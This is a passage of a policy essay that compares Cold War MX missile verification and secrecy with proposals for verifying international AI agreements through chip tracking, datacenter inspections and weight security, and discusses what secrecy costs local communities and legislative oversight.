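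The plan also allowed the Soviets to look inside the shelters by satellite. Each shelter would have two plugs in its roof, under five feet of earth, and crews would remove them at least once a year. The Office of Technology Assessment describes decoys with matching openings in the top. With decoys in all 23 shelters, the Soviets could see through the openings and confirm that there was no missile underneath. The truck also had viewing ports in its roof. The missile would have to wait elsewhere in the cluster during the check, and the crew would have to hide it again afterwards.

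An earlier design had four portholes in each shelter. The New York Review of Books reported that a Soviet satellite would use them to see which shelter held the missile. The Soviets would then have known the missile's position until the crew moved it.

The Air Force estimated that the barriers, ports and other extra features would cost about $1 billion. They were partly meant to set a precedent, so that the Soviets would make any mobile missiles of their own equally easy to count. The General Accounting Office thought that checking the missiles as they arrived should be enough, and recommended that the Pentagon reconsider the ports. Digging up every shelter roof once a year would cost money and keep damaging the land.

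Counting the missiles would not have settled whether SALT II allowed the shelters. Soviet officials maintained that each shelter was itself a fixed launcher, and the treaty banned new ones. American officials replied that a shelter could not launch anything without the separate launching equipment that came with the missile. The Office of Technology Assessment worried more that if the Soviets built shelters too, they could keep spare missiles in storage, then leave the treaty and quickly fill the empty shelters. They could also try to slip in a few extra missiles unnoticed.

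The shelters also gave the Soviets an incentive to add warheads. The United States would have to keep building shelters until they outnumbered the warheads aimed at them, and the Soviets would find it hard to stop adding warheads while the building continued. A treaty limiting warheads would help the Americans so much that Soviet negotiators could demand large concessions in return.

Submarines avoided most of these problems because each side could already count the other's submarine missiles without tracking every vessel at sea. Missiles on surface ships were much harder to reconcile with arms control, and SALT II would have banned them because negotiators found no way to let the other side count the ships without making those ships easy to follow and destroy.

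### Counting chips and checking what they do

The few factories that make advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to the MX assembly area. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from these factories onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret datacenters. Governments would declare the chips they already have, inspectors would visit and count them, and security cameras would show whether any left the building.

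Future chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Like the MX barriers, this might confirm that a chip was within a certain area without giving its exact position. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its responses, so the chips would need better protection against tampering. Counting would also start late, because around a million AI chips are already unaccounted for.

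Knowing where the chips are settles less than knowing how many missiles a country has, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work;
- confirming that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require;
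- accounting for everything that known datacenters do;
- confirming that nobody has a hidden datacenter or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence: security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three could start fairly soon. The technical methods need years of development, and the researchers expect that states could get around them unless much more research is done.

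Verification also requires strong protection for weights. To check that a model came from the declared training run, inspectors might have to repeat part of the run, which requires access to the model, data and code. If they could copy this material, they could use any inspection to steal it. Scher and Thiergart propose using small computing clusters that both governments trust to keep the material secret. They also want security strong enough to keep weights inside the monitored datacenter, because otherwise a state could run unmonitored copies elsewhere.

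Verification is at odds with MAIM's case against SL5, because weak security would undermine the inspections that could replace threats of sabotage. Some measures could serve both verification and security. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. These groups could still produce text answers to questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. The slow outside connection would also make the weights harder to steal.

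A hidden datacenter prevents verification, and its discovery would probably end an agreement. Dispersal mainly makes more work for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small datacenters. A bunker doesn't prevent verification as long as inspectors can go inside.

Inspectors learn things that a rival could use in a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while American negotiators wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

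Daley thinks AI could make this problem worse. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have one purpose, while a biological laboratory may make vaccines or weapons and hold unrelated commercial secrets. Datacenters fall between the two. Records of chip use could reveal an AI laboratory's research schedule, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, and better AI tools would extract more from the same records. A government that feared this would share less. Its rival would then have more doubts and demand more access, which would make the government more afraid.

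Daley wants monitoring systems that report only whether a state is complying and let that state check what they have collected. Researchers have reduced leaks in a few limited tests, but nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile state. It would also have to alert inspectors to a banned training run before anyone copies the finished model.

### What secrecy costs the public

The Air Force said where it wanted to build the MX missile shelters and meant to hide only which ones held missiles. A U.S. Senate committee could therefore hear from supporters and opponents in public when the administration asked for $93 million for planning and design. This openness also had a drawback. The General Accounting Office reported that delays to the environmental study made it harder to have the first missiles ready by July 1986, and it suggested a special law to speed up the transfer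 of land.

The wartime atomic bomb project shows what happens when a government hides a whole site. In 1943 the US Army made about 1,500 people leave their homes around Hanford, Washington, without telling them why. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war production, asked about the plant being built there but dropped the matter at the request of the war secretary, Henry Stimson. Most members of Congress voted for the project's money without knowing what it was for.

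Secrecy has already limited local consent to datacenters. In Midlothian, Texas, officials approved tax breaks for Google before the public knew it was the developer. People living near a secret government datacenter would know even less, and might not find out how much water and power it used or that a foreign military might want to destroy it. MAIM favors remote sites, which would put more of this danger on rural communities, as the MX missile plan would have in Nevada and Utah. The government would be asking these communities to host a datacenter placed there partly so that an attack on it would kill fewer people.

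Legislators could lose oversight too. American law allows the defence secretary to brief only the senior members of the defence committees on the most sensitive programmes. If a frontier AI project became one of these, a few legislators would have to judge its cost, safety and purpose, relying largely on what the people running it told them.

Concealment would make it harder for outside researchers to track compute. Epoch AI's measurements depend on satellite images, company announcements and public permits. Its maps may also help a foreign military planner, but a powerful state has its own satellites and hackers. Reporters, regulators and voters have few other sources, so closing the permit records would hurt the public more than a rival state. The flight that photographed xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, for example, mattered mostly to the people living nearby.

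Monitoring can also threaten the public. Baker and colleagues warn that it could concentrate information and power, and they limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so that inspectors would stay out of smaller users' work. They add that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government that splits its AI project into strict compartments leaves fewer people able to recognise a violation, which gives other states less reason to trust its promises.
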